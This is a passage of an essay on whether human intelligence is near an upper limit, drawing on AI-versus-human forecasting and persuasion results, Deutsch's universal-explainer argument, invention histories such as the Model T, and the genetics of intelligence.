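Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction can be tested because it allows people only simple tools. If people had the help of the same AI, they could copy its answers, and the claim that AI can't beat them would be almost impossible to refute. But Narayanan and Kapoor leave the word "meaningfully" open, and they say it is unclear how much to allow for known human weaknesses such as poor calibration in forecasting or limited patience in persuasion.

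### The forecasting results so far

On 5 September 2026, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hundreds of entrants compete in the cup, which is run by the forecasting website Metaculus, to predict events over the next few months. Other AIs came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours on it. But the humans who enter are not necessarily the best in the world, and luck matters a lot in a contest with about fifty questions.

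In July, the Forecasting Research Institute compared AI systems with superforecasters on its own test. Its report, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, describes the best systems as statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, though not clearly better. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute had to estimate how the same people would do on newer questions.

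Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the humans had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams do better than individuals. It also noted that one AI model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen, so the model may simply have repeated them. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the outcome, but its point about teams is good, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction specifically mentions teams.

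A fairer test comes from Metaculus, which regularly sets a team of professional forecasters against a team of the best bots on the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero would be a draw:

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
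| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in the summer of 2026 was far too small to distinguish from chance. But four of the ten professionals did better than every individual bot.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction has therefore held so far, but narrowly. A machine on its way to becoming much better than us would also match us at some point. The last two seasons are too close together, and too similar, to show whether the bots' performance is levelling off or about to surpass ours.

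Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that experts told him AI was probably worse than superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Those are the questions that matter most to anyone choosing between policies.

### How much is left to predict

Daniel Reeves, who writes the newsletter AGI Friday, thinks forecasting has little room left to improve. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026), he compares most predictions to forecasting next month's weather. In a 2010 study, he and his colleagues tested prediction markets on American football, baseball and film takings, and found them only 3 to 6 per cent better than very simple statistical models.

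Alexander replies in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sports are a bad guide, because leagues deliberately make them hard to predict. Salary caps and drafts keep the teams evenly matched, since few people would watch a contest with a known winner. In the sports data, the markets' Brier score was about 0.04 better than the score from saying 50 per cent every time. On Metaculus, where most questions concern politics and world events, the professionals' score was 0.13 better than that baseline.

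That shows world events are more predictable than football, but not how much remains to be predicted. Alexander makes three rough guesses, based on earlier advances in forecasting and on how far chess programs have surpassed grandmasters. He supposes that a market gives a 50 per cent chance to an event that will happen, and guesses that the best possible AI would give it 54, 56 or 62 per cent on average. If the market and the AI are both well calibrated, meaning that things they call 60 per cent likely happen 60 per cent of the time, those figures correspond to Brier scores of 0.23, 0.22 and 0.19, compared with the market's 0.25.

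So even on Alexander's most generous guess, about three-quarters of the error would remain. His numbers are rough, as he admits, and shouldn't be relied on heavily. But he and Reeves disagree less than they seem to. Both expect most of the uncertainty in such questions to remain however much forecasters improve, and they disagree about whether the remaining gains are tiny or modest.

### Debate champions and canvassers

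The evidence on persuasion is much less favorable to Narayanan and Kapoor. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

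The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best four in most groups won between £250 and £1,000. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
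|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching did not reliably make debaters more persuasive, even though it let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what the AI would have written in their place. The highest of the 318 estimates for individual humans was four points below the AI's average.

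In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

This does not refute the exact prediction, which was about people acting against their own interests. People willingly give away part of a small bonus, and for the same reason Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test that involved giving £20 to charity. The critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls their predictions about forecasting and persuasion "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified", but it was premature to call either one already falsified. However, Narayanan and Kapoor also gave persuasion as an example of a field where humans are essentially at the limit, which is wrong at least for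 text conversations.

The AI's lead came mostly from speed. It wrote replies of about 294 words in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues forced the AI to write at human speed and length, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines are faster but think speed is irrelevant in most areas, though it was decisive in this one. Word for word, the AI was no better than a champion debater, so there may be a low limit on how persuasive a short message can be.

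The effects also faded. At a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Even after a brilliant conversation, people talk to friends, read the news and gradually return to their old views.

### Could there be something we can never understand?

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch makes the more ambitious argument that humans are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. If he is right, humans could eventually understand anything that any other mind could.

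Deutsch builds on the computer science result that any general-purpose computer can run any program another computer can run, if it has enough time and memory. If thinking is a kind of computation and the brain is general-purpose, a human could carry out any line of thought that an alien or a machine could. Deutsch adds that people can invent new explanations, criticise them and replace them, and he sees no point at which this must stop. He accepts that another mind might be faster or have a better memory, but argues that people can make up for that with computers. He thinks that insisting some things would still be incomprehensible to us is an appeal to the supernatural.

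This is a serious argument against the idea that we relate to a superior mind as an ant relates to us. An ant can't learn algebra however long it lives. But the argument depends heavily on the condition "enough time and memory." The Technium makes the same objection to a related claim about machines, noting that computers are equivalent only with unlimited time and memory, which they never have in the real world.

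Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years works for about 290 million seconds. That is too little time to finish a line of reasoning that takes a billion steps at one second each. A machine that takes a million steps a second would finish it in about 17 minutes.

Mistakes also make long problems harder to solve. A careful person who makes an average of one mistake in every 10,000 steps has a 37 per cent chance of completing 10,000 steps without any. For 100,000 steps, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. She can check her work, but checking takes more of her limited time.

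Computers help, as Deutsch says, but they don't always help us understand. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check nearly two thousand cases. Mathematicians can follow the proof's strategy, but they rely on computers for the cases. If the most important truths in some field have only long explanations, people may depend on faster minds to find and check them, even if we can understand each step.

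An average student and Isaac Newton are both universal explainers in Deutsch's sense. But universality doesn't limit how much minds can differ in speed, memory and accuracy, and those differences largely decide what a person achieves in a lifetime.

### Where a low ceiling is plausible

A limit just above the best human performance is most plausible for short-range predictions about close contests, such as a match between two good teams or an election with tied polls. The useful facts are public, experts have already used them, and chance decides the rest. Such a limit is also plausible for tasks like planning delivery routes, where existing methods come within a few per cent of the best possible result.

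Reeves accepts this for forecasting but thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to treat forecasting as typical. He expects AI to become only slightly better than humans at forecasting but vastly better at most other things. He suggests that judging superintelligence by its forecasts would be like judging it by its results at Candy Land, a children's board game in which the players make no decisions.

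He is probably right that forecasting is unusual. A low ceiling is much harder to defend in much of science and engineering, where the answer may be scattered across a million papers or a cleverer method could replace years of calculation. Strategy falls somewhere in between, because a general can't know whether it will rain on the day of the battle, but a better general will have plans for both rain and dry weather.

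## What the Model T and other first versions show

People who expect minds far better than ours often compare the human mind to an early invention, usually the Ford Model T. In 1908 nobody had reason to think the Model T was the best car anyone could ever build. On this view, we have just as little reason to think the first species with science and cities has the best possible mind.

AISafety.info makes the argument without the Model T comparison, calling humans "just the first generally intelligent system that worked". *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, a sceptical essay, restates the argument as the claim that evolution "simply went with the first that came along".

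The strongest part of the argument is its explanation of why people keep first versions. Inventors try things until one works, and people use it because it is better than nothing, not because anyone has compared it with every alternative. The first design to work is likely to be one of the easiest to find, and the easiest designs to find are rarely the best. If general intelligence arose in a similar way, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the first example to be the best possible.

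But a design can fall short of the best and still be close to it. Suppose that 1,000 designs for a machine would work, and that inventors are equally likely to find any of them first. The first design found has a one in 1,000 chance of being the best, but if 400 of the designs perform within 10 per cent of the best, it has a 40 per cent chance of being one of those. To know how much a first version could be improved, we need to know how the other designs compare with it. We can't learn that from the coincidence argument, but we might learn it from the history of real inventions.

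### The Model T was not a first version

Karl Benz patented his three-wheeled motor car in 1886. It had about three-quarters of a horsepower and could reach about 10 miles per hour. The Model T went on sale 22 years later, when many companies were already making cars. Ford had started with an 8-horsepower Model A in 1903 and named its later models with later letters of the alphabet. *The Model T Put the World on Wheels* says the Model T came after "20 years of experimentation". Ford sold more than 15 million of them because they were cheap and reliable at a time when most cars were expensive and unreliable.

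So the Model T was a refined product for a mass market, and it still left a lot of room for improvement. The table compares a 1909 Model T with the average new American vehicle of model year 2024. The Model T figures come from The Henry Ford's museum record, *1909 Ford Model T Touring Car*, and the 2024 figures come from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2026). The museum record doesn't list fuel economy, so the table uses the range of values that Ford usually quotes.

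| | Model T | Average new US vehicle, 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 22 hp | 258 hp | × 11.7 |
| Weight | 1,200 lb | 4,354 lb | × 3.6 |
| Weight per horsepower | 54.5 lb | 16.9 lb | ÷ 3.2 |
| Fuel economy (miles per US gallon) | 13 to 21 | 27.2 | × 1.3 to 2.1 |

Engine power rose 29-fold in the 22 years between Benz's car and the Model T, or about 17 per cent a year. Since then it has risen nearly twelvefold, or about 2 per cent a year. The later rise partly reflects falling prices, since Benz's company had already built a 200-horsepower racing car in 1909, though it needed an enormous 21.5-litre engine.

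Fuel economy has improved much less than power. *The Model T Put the World on Wheels* reports that the car got 25 miles per gallon. If that is right, the average new vehicle gets only 9 per cent more. But the new vehicle weighs over three times as much. Going by Ford's usual figures for the Model T, it moves each ton of its weight roughly five to eight times as far on a gallon. Car makers used most of the improvement in efficiency to sell heavier and more powerful vehicles.

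This was partly a choice between power and economy. According to the EPA, fuel economy rose quickly between 1975 and the early 1980s while power and weight fell, and over the next twenty years all three trends reversed. But since 2004, fuel economy, power and weight have generally risen together. The trade-off between power and fuel economy was real in 1990, but it didn't prevent later cars from having more of both. Trade-offs between mental abilities may likewise hold for one brain design but not for another.

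Top speed improved for a different reason. Auto Express, a British car magazine, compared a Model T with a diesel Ford Fiesta. The Model T had 20 horsepower and a top speed of 45 miles per hour, while the Fiesta had 94 horsepower and a top speed of 111. At high speed most of an engine's power goes into pushing air aside, and the power needed rises with the cube of the speed. An engine 4.7 times as powerful would therefore have made the Model T only about 1.7 times as fast (the cube root of 4.7), or 75 miles per hour. The rest of the improvement came mainly from a more streamlined body and better gears. More speed would now be of little use to most drivers, since the British speed limit is 70.

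### Why some inventions levelled off

Other inventions differ even more in how much room their early versions left.

| Measure | Early figure | Later figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors in one processor | 2,300 (Intel 4004, 1971) | 208 billion (Nvidia Blackwell, 2024) | × 90 million |
| Longest flight | 260 metres (Wright brothers, 1903) | about 15,300 km (New York to Singapore) | × 59,000 |
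| Distance cycled in an hour | 35.3 km (Henri Desgrange, 1893) | 56.8 km (Filippo Ganna, 2022) | × 1.6 |
| Airliner cruising speed | 80 to 85 per cent of the speed of sound (late 1950s) | about the same today | × 1 |

Bell Labs demonstrated the first transistor, a device about a centimetre high, in 1947. Physics allowed engineers to make transistors thousands of times smaller, and every reduction made computers more useful, so companies kept paying for the next one. The number of transistors on a chip is still rising, though each new generation of factories costs more.

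The speed of processors did not keep up. The Intel 4004 ran at 740,000 cycles a second, and by 2004 the fastest desktop processors ran at 3.8 billion. Twenty years later the fastest had reached only about 6 billion, because chips had begun to produce more heat than a fan could easily remove. This was not a hard limit, since enthusiasts have pushed processors past 9 billion cycles a second by cooling them with liquid helium, but hardly anyone would pay for such a computer. Manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead.

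Aircraft show a similar split between distance and speed. The longest flights may not get much longer, but only because no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart. Cruising speed levelled off much earlier. Air moves faster over the top of a wing than the aircraft itself, so it reaches the speed of sound first, and the resulting shock waves greatly increase drag. The cost of the extra fuel and the noise kept airlines below the speed of sound. Concorde could carry passengers at twice that speed, but it burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet, and the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise.

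Meanwhile, airliners kept improving in ways that passengers hardly notice and that speed alone doesn't show. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated in 2020 that new jets burned 41 per cent less fuel for the same work than those of 1970.

The safety bicycle, with two wheels of similar size and a chain driving the rear one, appeared in 1885 and soon took its modern form. It had less room to improve because a person powers it. Even an elite cyclist can produce only about 400 watts for an hour, and going 10 per cent faster takes about a third more power because of air resistance. Some parts are also close to perfect. In 1999, engineers at Johns Hopkins University measured chains that passed on up to 98.6 per cent of the power put into them, so a better chain could add at most 1.4 percentage points.

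But the bicycle looks near its limit only if the rider has to sit upright. In 2016 Francesco Russo covered 92.4 kilometres in an hour by lying back inside a streamlined shell, 63 per cent further than Ganna's later record. Cycling's governing body had excluded such machines from its records in 1934, so racing teams spent decades improving a slower design. The upright bicycle is a local optimum that racing rules protect, though it also suits everyday riders because it is easier to park and easier for drivers to see.

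The bicycle also shows why differences between individuals are a poor guide to the best design. *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) argues that variation within one design is weak evidence of how hard a better one would be to find.

### Is the brain a new invention or a late model?

The human brain has some features of a new design, which would probably leave a lot of room for improvement, and some of a design that has been evolving for hundreds of millions of years, which might leave much less.

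The parts of the human brain are very old. David Linden, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins, told NPR (2010) that we still use a system of nerve signals that jellyfish developed 600 million years ago. The biologist Deric Bownds describes our nerve cells and signals as fundamentally similar to those of lobsters and beetles. The brain scientist Chet Sherwood also told NPR that an ape's brain has all the parts of a human one, although ours is about three times the size of a gorilla's.

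Linden likens the evolution of the brain to turning a 1925 Model T into a modern car by bolting on new parts while the engine is running. His point is that evolution can't switch the brain off and start again, because every generation needs a working one. He isn't arguing that first versions are rarely the best. Sandra Aamodt and Sam Wang reported his comparison in the New York Times in 2009, and Pasanek (2010) included it in a collection of metaphors for the mind.

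In a lecture, Linden (2008) also criticized the brain's parts, calling neurons "very inefficient processors of information". The journalist Sharon Begley quotes him describing the brain's design as "quirky, inefficient and bizarre". To show how slow nerves are, he asked NPR's audience to picture a giant with her head in Baltimore and one toe in the sea near South Africa. If a shark bit her toe on Monday, she would not feel it until Wednesday.

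That is roughly 70 metres per second. At that speed, a signal would travel from an ordinary person's toe to their head in about a fortieth of a second, which is fast enough for most purposes. Neurons also do well on other measures. In the same article, Aamodt and Wang list highly efficient energy use as one of the ways brains differ from computers.

Linden's account of how the brain evolved is less reliable. He compares the brain to an ice-cream cone, with a lizard's brain as the first scoop, a second scoop added in mammals and a third in apes. Most specialists in brain evolution now reject this view. Lizards and fish have the same main brain divisions as we do, and evolution changed all of them instead of adding new layers on top. If the specialists are right, even more of the human brain is a modified older design than Linden suggests.

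Humans do much newer things with these old parts. In Yudkowsky's dialogue *Surprised by Brains*, two observers argue about our early ancestors. The sceptic says that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without designing complex machines, so a species that has learned to make signals with its vocal cords will not change much. The believer answers that nothing like this has happened before, and that the first molecules to copy themselves were just as unprecedented. Brains are as old as the sceptic says, but the sceptic's conclusion does not follow, because old parts can do new things when they are combined in a new way.

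Benz's car was also a new combination of older parts. It had wire wheels like a bicycle's and a four-stroke engine of the kind that Nikolaus Otto had built in 1876. Cars went on to improve a great deal, while wheels, which were already thousands of years old, improved much less. An observer who saw the car as a late model of the cart would have badly underestimated how much it could improve.

The same distinction applies to the brain. Evolution has had 600 million years to improve neurons, so it is unlikely to find a much better one soon. It has had far less time to adapt the brain for abstract reasoning and language. If language is about 200,000 years old, which is only a rough guess, people have used it for about 8,000 generations. By Bostrom's figures, that is too few for a slightly helpful mutation to become common. Many small improvements to human reasoning could therefore still be rare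 or not have arisen yet.

But before language appeared, selection was already acting on apes' ability to remember places, predict what rivals would do and solve simple problems, and human reasoning probably uses many of the same circuits. If selection had made most of the improvements by then, human reasoning may be closer to its limit than its recent origin suggests. Nobody knows how much of it was new with language, so the brain's history can't show how much it could still improve.

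### Machines compared with muscles, wings and eyes

Machines let us compare what evolution has produced with what engineers can build. AISafety.info points out that skyscrapers are much larger than we are, bulldozers much stronger and aeroplanes much faster. The average new American vehicle is about as powerful as 480 elite cyclists riding at their one-hour limit. The common swift, the fastest bird reliably measured in level flight, reached about 112 kilometres per hour, and an airliner flies eight times as fast.

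In these cases evolution was nowhere near what physics allows. Animals are made of living tissue, which has to grow from a single cell, feed itself and heal. Flying at 900 kilometres per hour also would not have helped a swift, since it would have struggled to catch insects at that speed.

However, machines can have a much smaller lead in abilities that animals badly need. In 2022 a bar-tailed godwit, a wading bird that weighs well under a kilogram, flew about 13,560 kilometres from Alaska to Tasmania without landing. The longest airline route is only about 13 per cent longer. Muscles are also reasonably efficient compared with engines. A cyclist's muscles turn about a quarter of the energy they use into work. The best petrol engines in production cars reach about 40 per cent in ideal conditions, and much less in city traffic.

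The eye comes even closer to a physical limit. Light arrives in packets called photons, and nothing can detect half of one. In 1942 Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne showed people extremely faint flashes in the dark. They estimated that people could see a flash when about 500 rods, the cells we use for night vision, absorbed a total of 5 to 14 photons. Two of those photons would rarely have hit the same rod, so each rod must be able to respond to a single photon.

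In 2016 Alipasha Vaziri's group tested whether people can notice a single photon. Volunteers said which of two moments had contained it. They were right 51.6 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing, but 60 per cent of the time when they felt most confident. The effect is weak and needs repeating, but it is well established from recordings of single cells that the eye's rods respond to single photons.

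Even so, the eye as a whole uses only about one in ten of the photons that reach it. In the 1942 experiment, between 54 and 148 photons had to reach the front of the eye for 5 to 14 to be absorbed. The best electronic detectors catch more than nine in ten. An organ can therefore contain a part that is as sensitive as physics allows and still have room for a tenfold improvement overall.

Neurons do much worse on speed. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an If Anyone Builds It page by campaigners who want to stop the development of superintelligent AI, says that transistors switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Some neurons fire several hundred times a second, though the gap is still enormous. But a transistor does much less each time it switches than a neuron does each time it fires, so the difference in speed doesn't measure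 a difference in intelligence.

The eye and the godwit suggest that evolution comes closest to physical limits in abilities that many animals have needed for a very long time. Night vision is one of those abilities and proving theorems is not, so if this pattern holds, abstract reasoning should have more room for improvement. However, a few examples are weak evidence for a general rule.

### What the comparison can establish

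The Model T outsold every other car of its time but was far from the best possible car. Our lead over other animals is likewise compatible with the possibility of much better minds, so it is not a reason to think that human intelligence is near an upper limit. Anyone who thinks it is needs to show what sets the limit, as Hofman tries to do with the brain's wiring.

We can't tell from this comparison how far away the limit is. In the examples here, later versions improved by anywhere from almost nothing to a factor of 90 million, and the size of the improvement often depended on which feature we measured. People also tend to choose examples that support their case, such as transistors if they expect enormous progress in intelligence, or airliners if they don't. Nobody has a good way of deciding which inventions belong on the list, or which of them a mind most resembles.

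People may also leave room for improvement unused. Airlines gave up supersonic flight in 2003, when Concorde retired. An essay from the Foresight Institute suggests that something similar could happen with minds. It argues that groups of human-level minds with different specialities are likely to do as well as one superhuman mind, so the range of minds will probably extend "not too much" above our level.

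That might be a good reason to build few very large minds, as long as the work divides easily. But the essay guesses that the number of minds of each size will be inversely proportional to that size, a pattern it also attributes to living things. By that rule, there would still be one mind a thousand times the size of ours for every thousand minds of human size.

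## What differences between people show

The mathematician John von Neumann recited the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* from memory for ten or fifteen minutes, until a colleague asked him to stop. Enrico Fermi, a Nobel laureate in physics, told a former student that von Neumann was as far ahead of him in speed of thought as he was ahead of the student. The physicist Stephen Hsu retells both stories in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014). He thinks human DNA already contains what is needed to produce someone "as far beyond von Neumann as he was beyond a normal human".

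If Hsu is right, even the most intelligent people are far below the limit. But people would also differ greatly if von Neumann had an unusually undamaged version of the ordinary human brain. In that case, he may have been close to the best that the present human design can do. To choose between these possibilities, we need to know why people still differ genetically after so much natural selection.

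### Why people still differ

DNA is a string of about three billion chemical letters, and each of us inherits one copy from each parent. At most sites nearly everyone has the same letter, but any two people differ at a few million. *Heritability* is the share of the differences between people in a trait that comes from differences in their DNA. Studies of twins and siblings put it at 60 to 80 per cent for general intelligence, according to *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power*. Hsu notes that heritability can be much lower where many children lack food or schooling.

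No single genetic variant accounts for much of the difference in intelligence between people. Thousands are involved, and their effects seem to be roughly *additive*, meaning that each variant adds or subtracts the same amount whatever other variants a person has. A child's total is then like the number of heads in thousands of coin tosses, usually near the average and very rarely far from it.

Selection should gradually remove such differences by spreading the better version of each site to everyone. A population that had been at a firm optimum for long enough would have few heritable differences left, unless something kept renewing them.

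One explanation is that many variants hardly affect how many children people have. Scott Alexander's *Myers' Race Car Versus The General Fitness Factor* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) gives the example of a variant worth about 0.3 IQ points. About 20 per cent of both Europeans and Japanese have two copies of the same version, so selection probably hasn't strongly favoured either version since the two populations separated. Selection may just be slow, although Alexander infers, at least for the sake of argument, that the lower-scoring version must have some hidden benefit. If each extra IQ point raised the number of children by 0.1 per cent, a variant worth 0.3 points would need about 15,000 generations to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of the population, which is longer than our species has existed.

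Trade-offs can also keep both versions of a gene common, for example if one improves memory and the other saves energy. Or a variant may help people who have one copy and harm those who have two. One copy of the sickle-cell variant, for example, protects against malaria, but two cause a serious disease. In all these cases, most people lack many of the versions that would raise their intelligence, and someone who had them all might be far more intelligent than anyone alive.

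The other explanation is mutation load. Selection removes harmful variants, but copying errors produce new ones in every generation. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 working copies of a gene breaks in each generation, and that carriers of a broken copy have 1 per cent fewer children. Selection then removes broken copies as fast as new ones appear when their frequency is 0.00001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.001, or one copy in a thousand. People would therefore always differ, even if the species had reached its evolutionary ceiling.

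### Hsu's 100 standard deviations

Hsu's argument relies on the common genetic variants. If intelligence depends on N sites with equal effects, then one SD corresponds to roughly √N extra helpful variants. With 10,000 sites, that is 100 variants. Hsu puts von Neumann at perhaps 6 SD above average, which would give him only about 600 more helpful variants than the average person. Someone with the helpful version at every site would be about 100 SD above average. In a popular article for Nautilus, Hsu translated this into more than 1,000 IQ points, though he doubted that scores would mean anything at that level.

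The figure of 10,000 sites was a rough estimate. Hsu's group compared the DNA of several thousand people and found about 40 extra genetic differences for each standard deviation of difference in ability, but the random error was larger, at 50 to 100. Later studies make thousands of sites plausible. *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function* (2023) reports nearly 4,000 sites already linked to test scores or schooling. *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals* reports 12,111 common variants linked to height.

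Hsu's figure of 100 SD also depends on ignoring how common each version is, although his own data suggested that the harmful version is usually the rarer one. Elsewhere in the same paper, he gives an example where harmful versions have a frequency of 10 per cent. The average person would then have 1,000 harmful variants out of 10,000, with an SD of 30. A person with none would be about 33 SD above average, which is still enormous but only a third of Hsu's main figure.

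Hsu points to farm breeding as evidence that such combinations can work. Since the end of the nineteenth century, breeders have selected some lines of maize for high oil content and others for low, and the lines now differ by about 32 times the original SD. Breeding has also raised egg laying from about one egg a month in wild hens to almost one a day in farm hens. But an egg takes about a day to form, so farm hens are probably close to a physical limit on laying, which nobody could have found by counting variants.

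### Rocket cars with broken fuel tanks

In *The genetics of stupidity* (2012), the geneticist Kevin Mitchell argued that we should look for mutations that lower intelligence rather than genes that raise it. The mutations that made our ancestors more intelligent have spread to everyone, so they can't explain why people differ now. New mutations are much more likely to damage a working brain than to improve it. Mitchell suggested that general intelligence may partly measure how much of this damage a person has inherited.

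Grace illustrates the same idea with a yard full of rocket cars that look almost identical, though some can reach a few hundred miles per hour and others can barely move. This difference doesn't show that it is easy to make a rocket car faster, because the slow cars may just have broken fuel tanks. Their owner could repair those in an afternoon, but only because somebody had already designed a rocket car, which is far harder. The most intelligent people, Grace writes, could likewise be "better instantiations of the same design". Repairing everyone's mutations might produce many more people like von Neumann without showing anyone how to produce a better mind than his.

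Grace was writing about how quickly AI might pass through the human range, but her argument also means that the large gap below the best people doesn't show that anyone could be smarter than them. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* adds that breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, while adding a random part rarely makes it better. Neither point shows that the best people are near the physical limit, since the fastest car in the yard may be far slower than the fastest possible car.

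### The same sites, very different ceilings

We can compare the two explanations by giving them the same genetics. Suppose that intelligence depends on 10,000 sites, that their effects are equal and additive, and that a person inherits two copies of each, or 20,000 copies in all. If the harmful version has frequency q, the average person has 20,000q harmful copies, and the SD is √(20,000q(1 − q)) copies. A person with no harmful copies is therefore

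20,000q ÷ √(20,000q(1 − q)) = √(20,000q/(1 − q))

standard deviations above the average.

| Frequency of the harmful version | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful copies in the average person | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20 |
| One SD, in copies | 71 | 42 | 4.5 |
| Distance from the average to a person with none | 141 SD | 47 SD | 4.5 SD |
| Effect of one copy, if 1 SD is 15 IQ points | 0.2 points | 0.35 points | 3.4 points |
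| Chance of having none | 1 in a number with over 6,000 digits | 1 in a number with over 900 digits | 1 in 490 million |

(Hsu's figures are lower, at 100 and 33, because he counts one copy of each site instead of two.)

The ceilings differ because, as harmful versions become rarer, the average number of harmful copies falls much faster than the spread between people. When both versions are equally common, the average person has 10,000 harmful copies, and hardly anyone has fewer than 9,700. Everyone who has ever lived is in a narrow band in the middle of the possible range. When harmful copies are rare, the average person has only 20, and some people have almost none by chance. About 16 people alive today would have none, so humans would already have reached this ceiling.

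These distances cover only genetic differences. If heritability is 60 to 80 per cent, removing 20 rare harmful copies from an average person would raise their expected test score by 3.5 to 4 SD, to an IQ of about 152 to 160. People with a helpful upbringing could score higher.

Alexander wondered whether mutation load could differ enough between people to explain the gap between Niels Bohr, the physicist from a family of high achievers, and an underachieving neighbour. It could in the example with an average of 20 harmful copies, because about one person in six has 15 or fewer and about as many have 25 or more.

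However, mutation load implies a low ceiling only if people carry few harmful copies that affect intelligence. For rare variants, the ceiling is above average by roughly the square root of the average number of harmful copies per person, measured in standard deviations (SD). Mitchell says that we all carry hundreds of harmful mutations. If 400 of them affected intelligence equally, a person without them would be about 20 SD above average, far beyond anyone alive.

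### What studies of common and rare variants find

Geneticists can look for common variants with tiny effects, which would fit the first column of the table, and rare variants with large effects, which would fit the last.

There is now good evidence that common variants contribute. *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores* cites a 2018 study by Savage's group that combined data from 269,867 people and linked 205 regions of DNA to intelligence. Common variants explained about 19 per cent of the differences in test scores, or between a quarter and a third of the heritability estimated from families. The true share is probably higher, because most of the participants were in the UK Biobank, a British research database, where the reasoning test lasts only two minutes. Mitchell argued for mutation load partly because searches for common variants had found nothing when he wrote, and that part of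 his case no longer holds.

Rare variants are also linked to general ability. In *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition*, Fenner, Holmans and colleagues (2026) studied variants that appeared no more than five times among 76,783 people in the UK Biobank. These variants are about thirty times rarer than the rare variants in the table. Damaging variants were associated with lower general ability when they were in genes that people can rarely do without. None of the participants had schizophrenia, so the illness itself can't explain the lower scores.

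In a 2016 study, Sarah Spain and colleagues compared 1,409 people with estimated IQs above 170 to 3,253 people from the general population. They found no single rare genetic variant that reliably raised intelligence. Among the variants with the strongest apparent links to intelligence, fewer rare ones than expected were associated with high intelligence. This would make sense if rare variants mostly do harm, though the study covered only variants geneticists already knew about.

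We don't yet know precisely how much of the heritability of intelligence comes from common variants and how much from rare ones. The best general estimate comes from Pierrick Wainschtein and colleagues, who analysed the complete DNA of 347,630 people in 2025. On average across 34 traits, common variants accounted for about 68 per cent of the heritability estimated from families, and variants with a frequency below 1 per cent accounted for about 20 per cent. If intelligence is similar, rare mutations explain some of the differences between people but not most of them. Many common variants may also be slightly harmful, as Hsu supposed, so being common doesn't show that a variant is part of a trade-off.

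### How much measured effects shrink within families

Genetic variants can be linked to intelligence without affecting it. Parents who have a variant associated with longer schooling may earn more or read more to their children, which could help the children even if they don't inherit the variant. People also tend to marry partners with similar education, which makes unrelated variants occur together.

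Comparing siblings removes much of this bias, because chance decides which of a parent's two copies of a gene each child inherits. *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families* (2022), based on 3 million people, used people's genetic scores to estimate the direct effect of their own DNA, allowing for the scores of both parents. This direct effect was about 82 per cent of the effect in the general population for performance on intelligence tests, but only about 56 per cent for years of schooling.

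Other studies find that genetic effects on social outcomes shrink most when researchers compare siblings. In *Polygenic prediction of occupational status GWAS elucidates genetic and environmental interplay* (2024), effects on occupational status fell by more than half in these comparisons, with similar results for education and income. *Evaluating indirect genetic effects of siblings using singletons* (2022) cites an estimate that parents' genes affect their children's education through the home about half as strongly as the genes the children inherit. It estimates that one sibling's influence accounts for about a tenth of the total genetic association.

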